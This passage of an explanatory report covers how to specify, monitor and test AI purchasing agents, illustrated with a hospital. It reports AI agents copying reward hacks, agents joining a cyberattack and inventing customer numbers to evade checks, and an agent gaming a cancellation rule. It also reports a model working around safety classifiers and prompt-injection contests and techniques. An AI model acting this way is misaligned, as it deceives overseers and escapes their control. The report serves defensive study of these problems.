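In 2001, Ran Canetti introduced *universal composability*, a demanding standard for combining cryptographic protocols. The designers first describe an ideal service, such as an honest clerk who takes everyone's inputs and returns the right results. They then prove that no outside program, even one that chooses everyone's inputs and works with the attacker, can tell the real protocol and its attacker from the clerk and a simulated attacker. If the proof succeeds, an attacker can do no more harm in the real protocol than with the clerk.

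Designers of a larger system can therefore prove it safe with the clerk in place and then substitute the protocol. The result holds even if many other protocols are running at the same time. It depends on assumptions, usually including that some mathematical problem is hard to solve. Many two-party tasks can't meet the standard without a trusted set-up.

An equivalent for AI agents would need an exact description of the ideal service. The hospital could write one for "pay approved invoices" but hardly for "negotiate well". The equivalent would also need a proof covering every text an agent might read, but developers can only test a language model on samples. And it would have to account for anything the agents share, such as a memory or a model, because the basic theorem assumes that separate protocols share no secret state.

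In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) doubt that existing methods for secure joint computation will be enough for advanced agents. The hospital could still apply the standard to its payment program by treating the language model as part of the hostile surroundings.

### Five checkers with the same blind spot

Designers often add more checkers to make up for the weakness of each one. If five checkers each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss an attack is

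0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

Now suppose the five checkers use the same language model, and a fifth of each one's misses are attacks that fool all of them. Those attacks are 2% of the total. The remaining misses add less than 0.001%, so the joint miss rate is about 2%, which is 2,000 times the rate if all five missed attacks independently. Adding five more checkers of the same kind would hardly reduce it. Replacing one checker with another that also misses 10% of attacks, but independently of the rest, would cut the rate to about 0.2%.

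The hospital can estimate the overlap by giving all five checkers the same 1,000 attacks and counting how many get past all of them. If the checkers failed independently, the count would almost certainly be zero, but with this blind spot it would be about 20. An attacker who finds one of these messages can keep sending it, so the failure rate against that attacker would be higher than 2%.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recommends that monitors use different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different families. This may not remove every shared weakness, because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, different developers train their models on overlapping data.

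### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also fail together because they learn from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it, and instructed them not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete.

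When agents using GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Teams then shared a record of their members' code, labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced much of this to a sentence explaining that passing code would be accepted. In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

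Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the record cheated anyway. Cheating could also carry over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

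In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the next problem, no agent cheated.

Warnings from honest agents kept the share at 12% instead of 30%, but timing mattered. In a separate experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the cheat had already been accepted in the record.

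The agents may have taken the acceptance of a cheat as permission, or simply copied a method that worked. Vaid finds evidence for both. The rates may not apply to a hospital's agents, because most of the agents studied used one model, all the tasks were programming problems, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

But similar behaviour has appeared elsewhere. Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematics problems. One agent found a flaw in the grading system, and its exploit spread through a shared library and then through messages. Some agents reported the cheating but, according to Vaid, lacked the tools to stop it spreading. Franco and Gershenson describe an incident in which about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board. Roughly 90% of those active on it joined a cyberattack,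 although they recognised the attack was outside their task.

The hospitals' voting rule tolerates two dishonest agents out of seven. If each agent had an independent 5% chance of cheating, three or more would cheat about 0.4% of the time. But suppose every agent can see the others' conduct, and one that sees another cheat has a 44% chance of copying it. At least one agent would start cheating about 30% of the time, and when that happened, at least two of the other six would follow about 82% of the time. Overall, the voting rule would fail about 25% of the time.

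The hospitals should therefore limit the information their agents' language models receive about one another. They can publish the signed claims for vials so that an ordinary program can recalculate the shares, without showing the models how a dishonest hospital padded its claim. Vaid also suggests accepting work only after hidden tests and making sure warnings arrive before acceptance.

### Designing for the worst corrupted agent

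Developers can also assume that some agents will turn hostile and arrange the others to limit the damage. *MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) automates this as a game between two language models, a designer and an attacker. The designer proposes a set of agents, their tools and who may talk to whom. The attacker reads the proposal, picks the agents whose corruption would do the most harm, and rewrites their instructions. The designer then receives the five most damaging of 25 attacks and makes a new proposal. It aims for a high total score for the quality of normal work plus safety under attack.

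The starting systems already had common defences, but with one agent corrupted, their safety scores in four settings were between 1.5 and 3.2 out of 5. The redesigned systems scored between about 3.8 and 4.6, with little loss of quality. In many of them, a harmful action required one agent to request it, another to draft it and a third to approve it. An attacker trying to cause a specified harmful action succeeded 17% of the time against the redesigned travel planner, compared with 56% against ordinary defences.

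Most designs stayed fairly safe with up to three corrupted agents, but safety often fell steeply beyond that point, when the attacker controlled more than half the system. Designing for more corrupted agents could also lower quality. A personal assistant designed for three corrupted agents scored 1.5 for quality, compared with 3.4 when designed for one.

The method finds strong attacks but can't prove that it has found the worst one. AI judges assigned the scores, although they agreed well with people on 50 sampled runs. The attacker couldn't alter tools or communication links, and it tried only to cause harm, so a hospital would have to add the aim of stopping useful work.

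### What to check before connecting the agents

Hammond and colleagues sort failures between agents by what the agents want and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents share a goal but act in incompatible ways. *Conflict*, which they define broadly, occurs when agents with partly different goals fail to reach an outcome that would make some of them better off and none worse off. *Collusion* is cooperation that others have good reason not to want.

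Their driving experiment shows how competent agents can miscoordinate. They trained one model to give way to emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for two models without this training.

Making each agent loyal to its own principal doesn't prevent conflict. Hammond and colleagues cite simulations of shared fishing grounds, pastures and pollution in which even the most advanced models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Those models are now old, but loyal agents can still have a reason to overuse a shared resource.

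Collusion doesn't require an explicit agreement. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors.

For the hospitals, these classes suggest the following checks:

| Class | What could go wrong | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | One agent counts vials and another counts boxes, or each expects the other to place an urgent order | Every pair of agents interprets the same messages in the same way, including after one of them gets an update |
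| Conflict | The supply halves, and each agent protects its own patients by taking extra | The agents keep to their shares in a severe shortage, and a dispute ends when the cause does |
| Collusion | Three hospitals inflate their claims together, or an approving agent passes whatever a copy of itself proposes | Claims match patient records, and approvals don't change much when a different model does the approving |

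The order in which agents speak can also alter a group's decision dramatically, according to *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), which reports that early judgements spread whether or not they are right. Seven agents can speak in 5,040 orders, so the hospitals would have to test a sample of them, including some in which a dishonest agent speaks first.

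## Enforcing the specification while the system runs

Tests before launch cover only a sample of what the purchasing agent will meet, so the hospital also needs a *run-time monitor* once the agent handles real money. This program sits between the language model and the tools, so an attacker who has completely fooled the model still has to get past the monitor. It compares every proposed action with the rules and the trace so far, then passes the action on or blocks it.

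### What a monitor can do by watching and halting

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program and stop it just before a violation. The answer is safety properties and no others, for three reasons:

- The monitor sees a single run, so it can't enforce a rule that compares runs, such as the rule that no supplier learns another's price.
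- It can't see the future. If the run so far breaks a rule, the monitor has to stop it, even if a later action would have put things right, because that action may never come.
- It has to act at a definite moment. "Every request eventually gets an answer" never provides one, because no finite record can break it.

A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties, such as "the order goes out within two working days", because the deadline can still pass after the monitor halts the agent. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's result by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The hospital's monitor can prevent a payment, but it can only observe a supplier's message or the passing of time.

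Schneider's simplest example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it blocks all sending in the second. The hospital could similarly stop the agent from writing to one supplier after it has read another's price. This rule also blocks harmless messages, but a monitor can enforce it.

The monitor must also cover every route to the action, and the agent must not be able to alter the monitor. If the agent can pay by card on a website as well as through the bank, a monitor that covers only the bank link will miss the card payments.

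### Holding actions back

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors that can also suppress actions and insert new ones. Such a monitor can let the program continue as if its actions had gone through, hold them until the whole sequence is valid, and then release them together. For example, it can hold a hospital's order for a refrigerated drug and send it only if the agent books somebody to receive it.

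This lets a monitor enforce *renewal properties*, under which an endless run is valid exactly when it keeps reaching points where the run so far is valid. They include every safety property and some liveness properties, such as "a run that does anything eventually performs an audit". They don't include the hospital's rule that every request gets an answer, because requests can overlap so that one is always waiting.

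A monitor also can't hold back an action whose result has to come from outside. If the agent needs a supplier's answer before it can continue, the monitor has to let the question go out and can't take it back later.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* describes a monitor that keeps each duty on a list until the agent fulfils it. If a duty must be fulfilled next, the monitor rejects any other action. It can also withhold incoming data that breaks one of the contract's assumptions. But it can't make the model produce the required action, so a duty still on the list at the end of the session counts as a failure.

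### Rules checked at each tool call

Dantas and colleagues sort the 38 studies in their survey partly by when the check happens. In fifteen studies it happens before the agent acts, in eight while it acts, and in six afterwards. The rest don't define when it happens. Checks made afterwards help auditors but can't prevent harm. According to the survey, run-time monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules, although its guarantees cover only single actions or short sequences.

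The most direct technique is to write rules in a small language and have a program check them at each tool call. Rules written in AgentSpec, one such language, prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by coding agents, and each took milliseconds to check.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, make the agent obtain a short-lived, signed permission for every call. In a slightly simplified version of their language, the hospital's rule might be:

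```
grant pay_invoice {
  resource: "bank/payments"
  requires: [look_up_account]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  bound_params: [account]
}
```

The agent must already hold a valid permission to look up the account. The new permission covers one payment and expires after 30 seconds. The last line requires the account number to come from a source the hospital trusts. A second program checks the signature, the time limit and the remaining budget before the call reaches the bank.

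The system also gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after every refused or abnormal action. After two such actions the agent can no longer change anything, and after three it loses all permissions. This contains a hijacked agent quickly, but a supplier could disable an agent by planting instructions that provoke three refusals, so the hospital would need the separate fallback it has planned for urgent orders.

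### Labels that follow the data

According to Dantas and colleagues, rules about which tools an agent uses, and in what order, are common. But none of the seven systems they compared fully checks whether an identifier the agent supplies, such as a customer number, is genuine. Source labels can help with this check. The hospital's software labels each piece of data with its source, and the monitor refuses any payment whose account number isn't labeled as coming from the finance officer's list.

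The labels have to persist through processing. In *SPA* (2026), a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted, so an attacker can't remove the label by having the model rewrite the text. An action that the agent takes only because of something in the email is also labeled untrusted.

The cautious approach is to give every output the labels of everything the model has read. Once the agent reads a single quotation, all its later orders would be untrusted, and a strict monitor would block them. *Sightline* (2026) calls the unnecessary labels *label creep*, and reduces it by estimating which inputs influenced each call. In a test, a monitor using these estimates blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack. With so few calls, the true failure rate could still be about 10%.

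AgentCap records the values that each source supplied and rejects an account number that appeared only in untrusted text, so it doesn't have to estimate influence. This works for numbers, which the agent copies exactly, but not for a choice of supplier, because a quotation can influence that choice even if the agent copies none of its text.

Labels can also be wrong. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that their system can't correct for a source that somebody trusted by mistake. If the hospital trusts a supplier directory that suppliers can edit, the monitor will approve a thief's account. Software should therefore assign labels by the channel the data arrived through, and nothing in the data should be able to change them. *APPA* (2026) lets data from unlabelled tools pass through intermediate steps, and when a classifier later assigns a label, a preset limit caps how much trust the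 classifier can grant.

### Contracts that allow for mistakes

Some rules are too loose for a monitor to block every breach. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses contracts which require, roughly, that an agent that falls more than *δ* short of full compliance recovers within *k* steps with probability at least *p*. The hospital could require that in 95% of negotiations, the agent follows at least 90% of its bargaining guidelines, or gets back to that level within five messages. Such a contract would be a mistake for payments, because good behaviour later doesn't bring the money back.

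The monitor also calculates a drift score:

D = 0.6 × (share of rules broken, by weight) + 0.4 × (change in the mix of actions)

Both parts of D range from 0 to 1, and the second compares the agent's recent actions with a session known to be good. If the agent breaks 10% of its rules and its mix of actions differs from that session's by 0.25, D is 0.16. An attacker who shifts the agent's behaviour slowly could stay below any alarm level.

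Another system in the survey, ProbGuard, learns from past traces to forecast violations. In tests on autonomous driving, it predicted violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms. It cut household agents' unsafe behaviour by about 65%, and they still completed 80.4% of their tasks.

### Soteria: proving the plan first

All these monitors check an action only when the agent proposes it. By then the agent may have reached a point where no permitted action can complete the task. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the agent's whole plan before the agent calls any tool.

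The specification has two parts. A *tool contract* states what must be true before a call and what the tool guarantees afterwards. A payment tool may require a positive amount and promise a confirmation number. *Rules over traces* connect several calls. The airline in one benchmark allows an agent to cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger hasn't yet flown any part of it. The hospital's version might be:

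for every call p to *pay*, there is an earlier call c to *look up account*, with supplier(c) = supplier(p) and result(c) = account(p)

In the first stage, a language model writes a plan as a set of steps, each with at most one tool call and conditions that determine the next step. Dafny, a program that proves statements about other programs, then checks that every call meets its contract, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every possible path obeys the rules. A plan that pays before looking up the account fails this check, so no money moves. The model gets up to eight retries, with an explanation of each error. With reusable sub-plans for standard procedures, 65 of 68 plans passed, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

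The second stage is a run-time monitor, which is needed because the agent may depart from its plan and some rules may remain unproved. The monitor adds each proposed call to the trace, blocks the call if the extended trace would break a rule, and shows the agent the remaining steps of the plan. The plan also covers duties that a monitor can't enforce by blocking. For example, one benchmark requires an agent to read a file back after writing it, and the proof shows that every path through the plan includes this step.

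The team tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. The table shows the results for the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6. A task counts as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule.

| Benchmark | No safeguard | Best of three other safeguards | Soteria | Cost per task, without and with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings, 50 tasks | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 and $0.80 |
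| Retail orders, 114 tasks | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% | $0.37 and $0.64 |
| Files and documents, 43 tasks | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% | $0.97 and $0.43 |

Soteria has more overhead in conversations because it writes a new plan at each turn. On the file tasks it needs only one plan, which avoids wasted steps.

No model broke a rule under Soteria, while the best other method avoided violations in 93.0% of tasks. But the researchers measured violations with the same formulas that the monitor enforces, so a perfect score mainly shows that the monitor works. With proved plans but no monitor, two of the models followed all the rules in only 80% and 58% of airline tasks. Soteria's lead in completed tasks also depends on how much planning it is allowed. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three retries, it completed an average of 50.8% of tasks, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec, and the margins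 of error overlapped.

### Two systems under attack

Soteria's benchmarks contain no attacker. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested their own system and a rival, Progent, on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, with the same 26-billion-parameter model as the agent:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed under attack | User's task completed without an attack | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
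| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% | None |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% | Model calls to write and update rules for each task |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% | Microseconds per decision, no model calls |

The comparison used only 16 different user tasks, and the difference between the two systems without an attack isn't statistically significant. They differ under attack because Progent's automatic version derives its rules from the user's request, while NOMOS derives its rules from a written policy that allows payments only to parties the user has named or paid before. A request to pay a bill "like last month" doesn't name an account, so Progent's rules can't specify one, and they allow a payment to the attacker's account. Progent also reports no successful attacks with hand-written rules. AgentCap reduced successful attacks to zero on two benchmarks with GPT-5.4.

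The hospital should take payment rules from its own specification, because a pharmacist ordering gloves will rarely mention a bank account.

### Permitted calls that do harm

A monitor can detect a tool call but not what the call means. In one airline task without safeguards, an agent upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, and received full marks on the benchmark. Soteria's monitor would have blocked the cancellation because the agent hadn't checked for flights already flown. But an agent that made this check, upgraded the cabin and looked up the reservation again would satisfy the cancellation rule as the researchers wrote it.

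NOMOS has a similar gap. Its policy allows payments to anyone the user has paid before, and in 8 of 288 banking runs the agent sent an injected payment to such a person. A monitor of tool calls also can't stop an attack that aims only to make the agent say something false to its user.

Designers can use a second language model to judge what a call is for, but a weak judge either blocks too many calls or lets too many attacks through. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), one small model blocked 78% of all calls. Another blocked only 12%, but successful attacks fell only from 45 to 30 in 949 runs. Stronger judges would probably do better, but an attacker can try to fool them too. The hospital can instead write more of what it intends into the rule, for instance by totalling all orders for the same goods within a week and comparing that total with the 5,000-euro limit.

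### Rules that say the wrong thing

Writing rules by hand is slow, so most of these systems use a language model to draft them. Yu and colleagues found structural defects in 37% of the draft rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. For example, the policy required authenticating the user before any action, but the model's draft rule also blocked the authentication tools, so no conversation could begin.

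Simple checks catch many such errors. NOMOS tests whether each rule refers to tools and inputs that exist, and whether the rule blocks the very step needed to satisfy it. It then replays recorded sessions to find rules that would have stopped legitimate work. During development, these replays exposed a rule that blocked 95.9% of the calls it covered in successful runs.

A rule can pass these tests and still be too weak. NOMOS allowed one harmful calendar entry because a compiled condition was looser than the policy it came from. People still need to compare the rules with the policy. For Soteria this took a few hours per benchmark, and the team had to correct some rules and add missing ones while auditing the results. *TraceGrant* (2026) had better results with generated contracts. Five of the 97 were too strict and none was too permissive, though each covered only one task.

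### Blocked attacks and unfinished work

Strict rules also block legitimate work. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), at least one rule fired in 19 of the 24 banking runs that contained no attack. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a list of approved payees with two current models that already resisted every attack in the test. The list reduced completed tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee.

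Dantas and colleagues call the most severe form of this problem the *verifier tax*. In one study of two open-weight models, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents tried others, for example by inventing customer numbers to get past an identity check. The survey gives this finding its lowest certainty rating because it rests on a single study in a narrow setting. The figures probably don't apply to stronger models, but any agent that keeps pursuing a blocked goal could behave this way.

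The best reply is to give the agent a permitted next step. Soteria does this with its plan. Another system in the survey, Agent-C, steers the model towards a permitted call while the model is writing it. This raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion rate from 66.1% to 70.6%, so enforcement doesn't always reduce useful work.

Some blocked payments also do less harm in practice than benchmark results suggest. A benchmark counts a refused first payment as a failure because there is nobody to ask for approval. At the hospital, the monitor can send the new account to the finance officer and let the agent continue with other orders. This delays the payment by up to two working days, which is acceptable for gloves but not for an urgent drug from a new supplier. For urgent drugs, the pharmacist and the finance officer should approve several suppliers and their accounts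 in advance.

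## Judging whether the specification is met

Suppose the hospital's director has to sign the document that lets the purchasing agent spend real money. The director didn't write the specification and can't read its formulas, but has to judge whether it contains the right requirements and whether the agent meets them.

Engineers use the word *validation* for checking that the requirements are right and *verification* for checking that the system meets them. A system can pass one and fail the other. The British bank's cash machines worked as designed, so they would have passed verification, but the design let thieves take other people's money.

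Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that verification can in principle be perfectly accurate, whereas validation can't. They consider the assumptions about a system's surroundings to be among the most difficult and error-prone parts of the whole job. They divide verification into three tasks:

- **Intent:** the detailed design satisfies the requirements. At the hospital, the formula for approvals has to capture the whole approval rule.
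- **Correctness:** the software does what the detailed design prescribes.
- **Innocuity:** anything else in the system does no harm. The agent's software might include a web browser that no requirement calls for, and the agent could use it to pay by card.

### An argument the director can inspect

An *assurance case* is a set of claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument joining the two. Large claims rest on smaller ones, and the smallest rest directly on evidence. The hospital's case might include these two claims:

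| Claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays only accounts that the finance officer has confirmed | A proof about the payment program, and a list of every route to the hospital's money | Money can move only through a program that ignores account numbers from the language model, so it doesn't matter what a supplier persuades the model to do |
| The agent never tells one supplier another's price | 400 attempts to extract a price, all unsuccessful | Real suppliers will try much the same things as the testers did |

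The argument for the claim about prices is far weaker, because a supplier who has read the specification will try something else. A large number of test results can hide this weakness. The director should therefore read the arguments most closely and ask somebody outside the project to try to refute them. For instance, if an argument relies on multiplying the failure rates of several checkers, the critic should ask whether those checkers share a language model.

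Bloomfield and Rushby prefer arguments like the one about payments, which require little trust in the AI because simpler programs guard it. They acknowledge that this isn't always possible. For example, a program that guards a driverless car has to recognise other vehicles, and usually needs AI to do so.

### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined how well current tests support claims about agents that help commanders track forces, draft plans and allocate units. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and worked out what the practices take for granted. They identified eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken:

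| Testers assume that | An agent weakens this because |
|---|---|
| One test can stand for a whole class of similar situations | It invents its own sequence of steps, so two similar requests can lead to very different actions |
| They can list the inputs in advance | It chooses what to look up and read |
| Its connections to other systems are fixed | It can gain tools and sub-agents after approval |
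| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory can carry over between trials |
| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Its memory can change its behaviour while the software stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | It reorders its priorities as circumstances change |
| Parts behave the same way once combined | One agent's output, often in ordinary language, becomes another's input |
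| A person can follow what it is doing and step in | It may act too quickly, or in too many places at once |

The claims may be sensible and the test results accurate, but the argument connecting them no longer holds. Richard and colleagues inferred this from the properties of agents and test methods, not from experiments. Classified military programmes may already have solved some of the problems.

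### Sound adaptation or drift?

In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, an agent coordinates the strategic, operational and tactical levels of a military command and reorders their priorities as a campaign develops. The agent may be responding to new intelligence, as it should, or it may have misread the commander's intent. Either way, the commander sees the same list of priorities, and the lower levels reassign their units to match.

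The hospital could face the same problem if the purchasing agent starts buying saline from a more expensive supplier. The orders would look the same whether the usual supplier had missed two deliveries or the expensive one had planted a note in the agent's memory.

Richard and colleagues describe several methods that help. Detailed logs record which memories and messages the agent used, though not which of them changed its decision. Staff can then replay the decision with the recorded inputs, altering one item of memory at a time. If the agent returns to the usual supplier when they remove the planted note, but not when they remove the record of the missed deliveries, the note is probably the cause. They have to run each version many times because the agent may choose differently even when nothing has changed. A person must still decide whether the cause was legitimate, which is easier if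 every item in memory is labeled with its source.

### Narrow claims with expiry dates

Richard and colleagues conclude that the published methods can't support a broad claim about how a whole system will behave. They derive ten narrower claims and think that evidence could still support claims of the following kinds, provided the methods mature:

- The agent is suitable for a defined role under defined conditions.
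- Testers can recognise a bad sequence of steps even when the final answer looks fine.
- A program checks the most consequential actions before they take effect.
- The variation between repeated runs stays within a known range.

In its case, the hospital should therefore claim that the agent can buy listed supplies from 12 known suppliers, not that it is "safe for purchasing". Testers who use a language model to judge sequences of steps must also test the judge. The paper cites a finding that rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions can raise such a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

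The ten claims don't cover human supervision, because the evidence for it has to come from studies of people. If the hospital's case relies on the finance officer catching mistakes, somebody must measure how many the officer catches.

Evidence can also go out of date without anyone noticing. In another of the paper's scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of the sea around a group of warships and passes it from one watch to the next, without marking which parts are observations and which are its own inferences. Nobody has changed the software, so no procedure requires a new test, yet the agent no longer behaves like the one testers approved. Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. Mirto and colleagues classed only 14 of their 262 papers as mainly about whether validity lasts over time, compared with 105 about behaviour.

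Richard and colleagues recommend making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty and setting conditions for when test results expire. The hospital's confidentiality test results might expire after 90 days, or sooner if anybody changes the model, its tools or its instructions, or if suppliers start using a new kind of attack. To detect undeclared changes, staff can keep a frozen copy of the approved agent, including its original memory, and give both the copy and the current agent a sample of each week's requests.

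Some faults appear only once a system is in use. Anthropic found through internal monitoring that Claude Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A test of 3,000 independent trials would have at least a 74% chance of missing behaviour that rare.

The assurance case needs maintenance. The blogger Zvi describes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* how Anthropic updates its argument about alignment risk by stating what has changed since the previous release. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic left five of eight main claims unchanged. Greater capabilities weakened some of the others, but Anthropic judged that its conclusions still held. Zvi likes the format but fears that the company will dismiss each small change and keep repeating a case that is no longer convincing. The hospital can reduce this risk by having someone read the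 whole case afresh once a year.

### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose that testers run 3,000 independent trials and the agent never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The largest p that would still produce one 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives approximately this upper bound.

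This sounds reassuring until one considers how many attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attacker tries 1,000 times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

The chance is lower if some targets resist every attempt, as they did in the tests of Claude Opus 4.6. To be 95% confident that this attacker has no more than a 1% chance, the hospital would need about 300,000 trials without a successful attack. Limiting the number of attempts is much easier. At the same 0.1% rate, an attacker who gets ten tries succeeds about 1% of the time. The hospital could therefore cap how many messages a supplier may send per order before a person must review them.

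According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a system that has run for n hours without failing has roughly an even chance of running for another n, if nothing else is known about it. If independent analysis of the design has already made the engineers 95% confident that it contains no faults, they can expect about 10n more hours without a failure. This is why aircraft makers don't rely on testing alone. They would have to run a system for about 115,000 years to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

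These calculations assume that the trials resemble future use, but an attacker can make future use different. Suppose a certain phrase always fools the agent and appears in one in 10,000 test messages on average. A test of 3,000 messages would miss it 74% of the time, and the agent could pass with a perfect score. An attacker who discovered the phrase would succeed on the first attempt.

In a competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, contestants made 1.8 million attacks on agents powered by 22 models and caused more than 60,000 policy violations, a success rate of about 3%. The organisers then used these data to build a benchmark of attacks, which succeeded nearly 100% of the time against every agent they tested. Those agents are now old, but selecting the attacks that work will always give a higher success rate than averaging over all of them.

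### Tests in which attackers can adapt

A useful test lets attackers see what happened and try again. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, contestants could read an agent's response and revise their message before submitting it for judgment. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios, 18 involving ordinary tools, 15 programming and eight operating a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and its final answer to the user gave no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the answer.

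In all, 8,648 attempts succeeded, about 3% of the total. Successes against every model kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so the contestants don't seem to have been running out of ideas when the three-week contest ended. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several model families. An attacker could therefore practise on one company's model before attacking another's.

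The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the security firm Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026. It also describes a three-week contest, with large prizes, for attacks on agents as companies deploy them.

Newer models do much better, especially with safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with two safeguards on, compared with 3.7% without them. One safeguard scans incoming text for hidden instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions. The result is strong, but even if the scenarios were an independent random sample, no successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%.

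Willison (2026) discusses a case in which some 2,000 people made about 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of an email agent, and all of them failed. Willison still advises against deploying an agent where a successful prompt injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

The director should ask the agent's vendor how the success rate rises with the number of attempts. Many vendors don't publish this. In VentureBeat's mid-2026 comparison of four developers, only Anthropic published it. OpenAI gave a single score, and Google and Meta gave no results for repeated attempts.

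The agent may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the two configurations of Anthropic's latest model, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, express this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The hospital can partly avoid this problem by mixing planted attacks into the agent's ordinary messages while a person holds back every payment.

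### Testing the specification itself

None of these tests can show that the hospital wrote the right rules. To check that, staff can look for unwanted behaviour that the specification allows. They write short histories of what the agent might do, decide whether each is acceptable, and only then compare it with the rules. In one history, the pharmacist orders gloves and the agent pays a genuine supplier 40 euros for a box that cost 4 euros last month. The agent has broken no rule, because the account is confirmed and the order is under 5,000 euros. The hospital limits price rises to 20% in suspicious mode but not in normal mode.

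Staff should also look for wanted behaviour that the rules forbid. Suppose the smallest available pack of an urgent drug costs 6,000 euros. The agent can never buy it, because no principal can raise its spending limit by message. Splitting the purchase into two orders would defeat the purpose of the limit, so the specification should require the agent to pass such orders to staff immediately.

Fixing one kind of fault can create the other. If the hospital prohibits all price increases above 20%, the agent can't buy saline in a real shortage. A better rule would require a person's approval above that level. After every change, staff should run all the histories through the rules again.

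A second team should derive its own requirements from the hospital's losses, without seeing the first team's list. The team can adapt a traditional method of hazard analysis, in which analysts ask what would happen if each message were late, wrong or absent. For AI systems, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding "is a lie" to these conditions. In the drone wargame, a separate team found 11 attacks that the defenders had missed.

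Comparing the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many requirements both teams missed. Suppose the first team finds 12 requirements, the second finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second team has found two-thirds of the first team's requirements. If it has also found two-thirds of all the requirements, there are about 15 in total. The teams have found 14 between them, so about one is still missing. The real number missing is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

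Finally, staff can change one assumption at a time and see which claims still hold:

| Changed assumption | Claim that fails | Claim that still holds |
|---|---|---|
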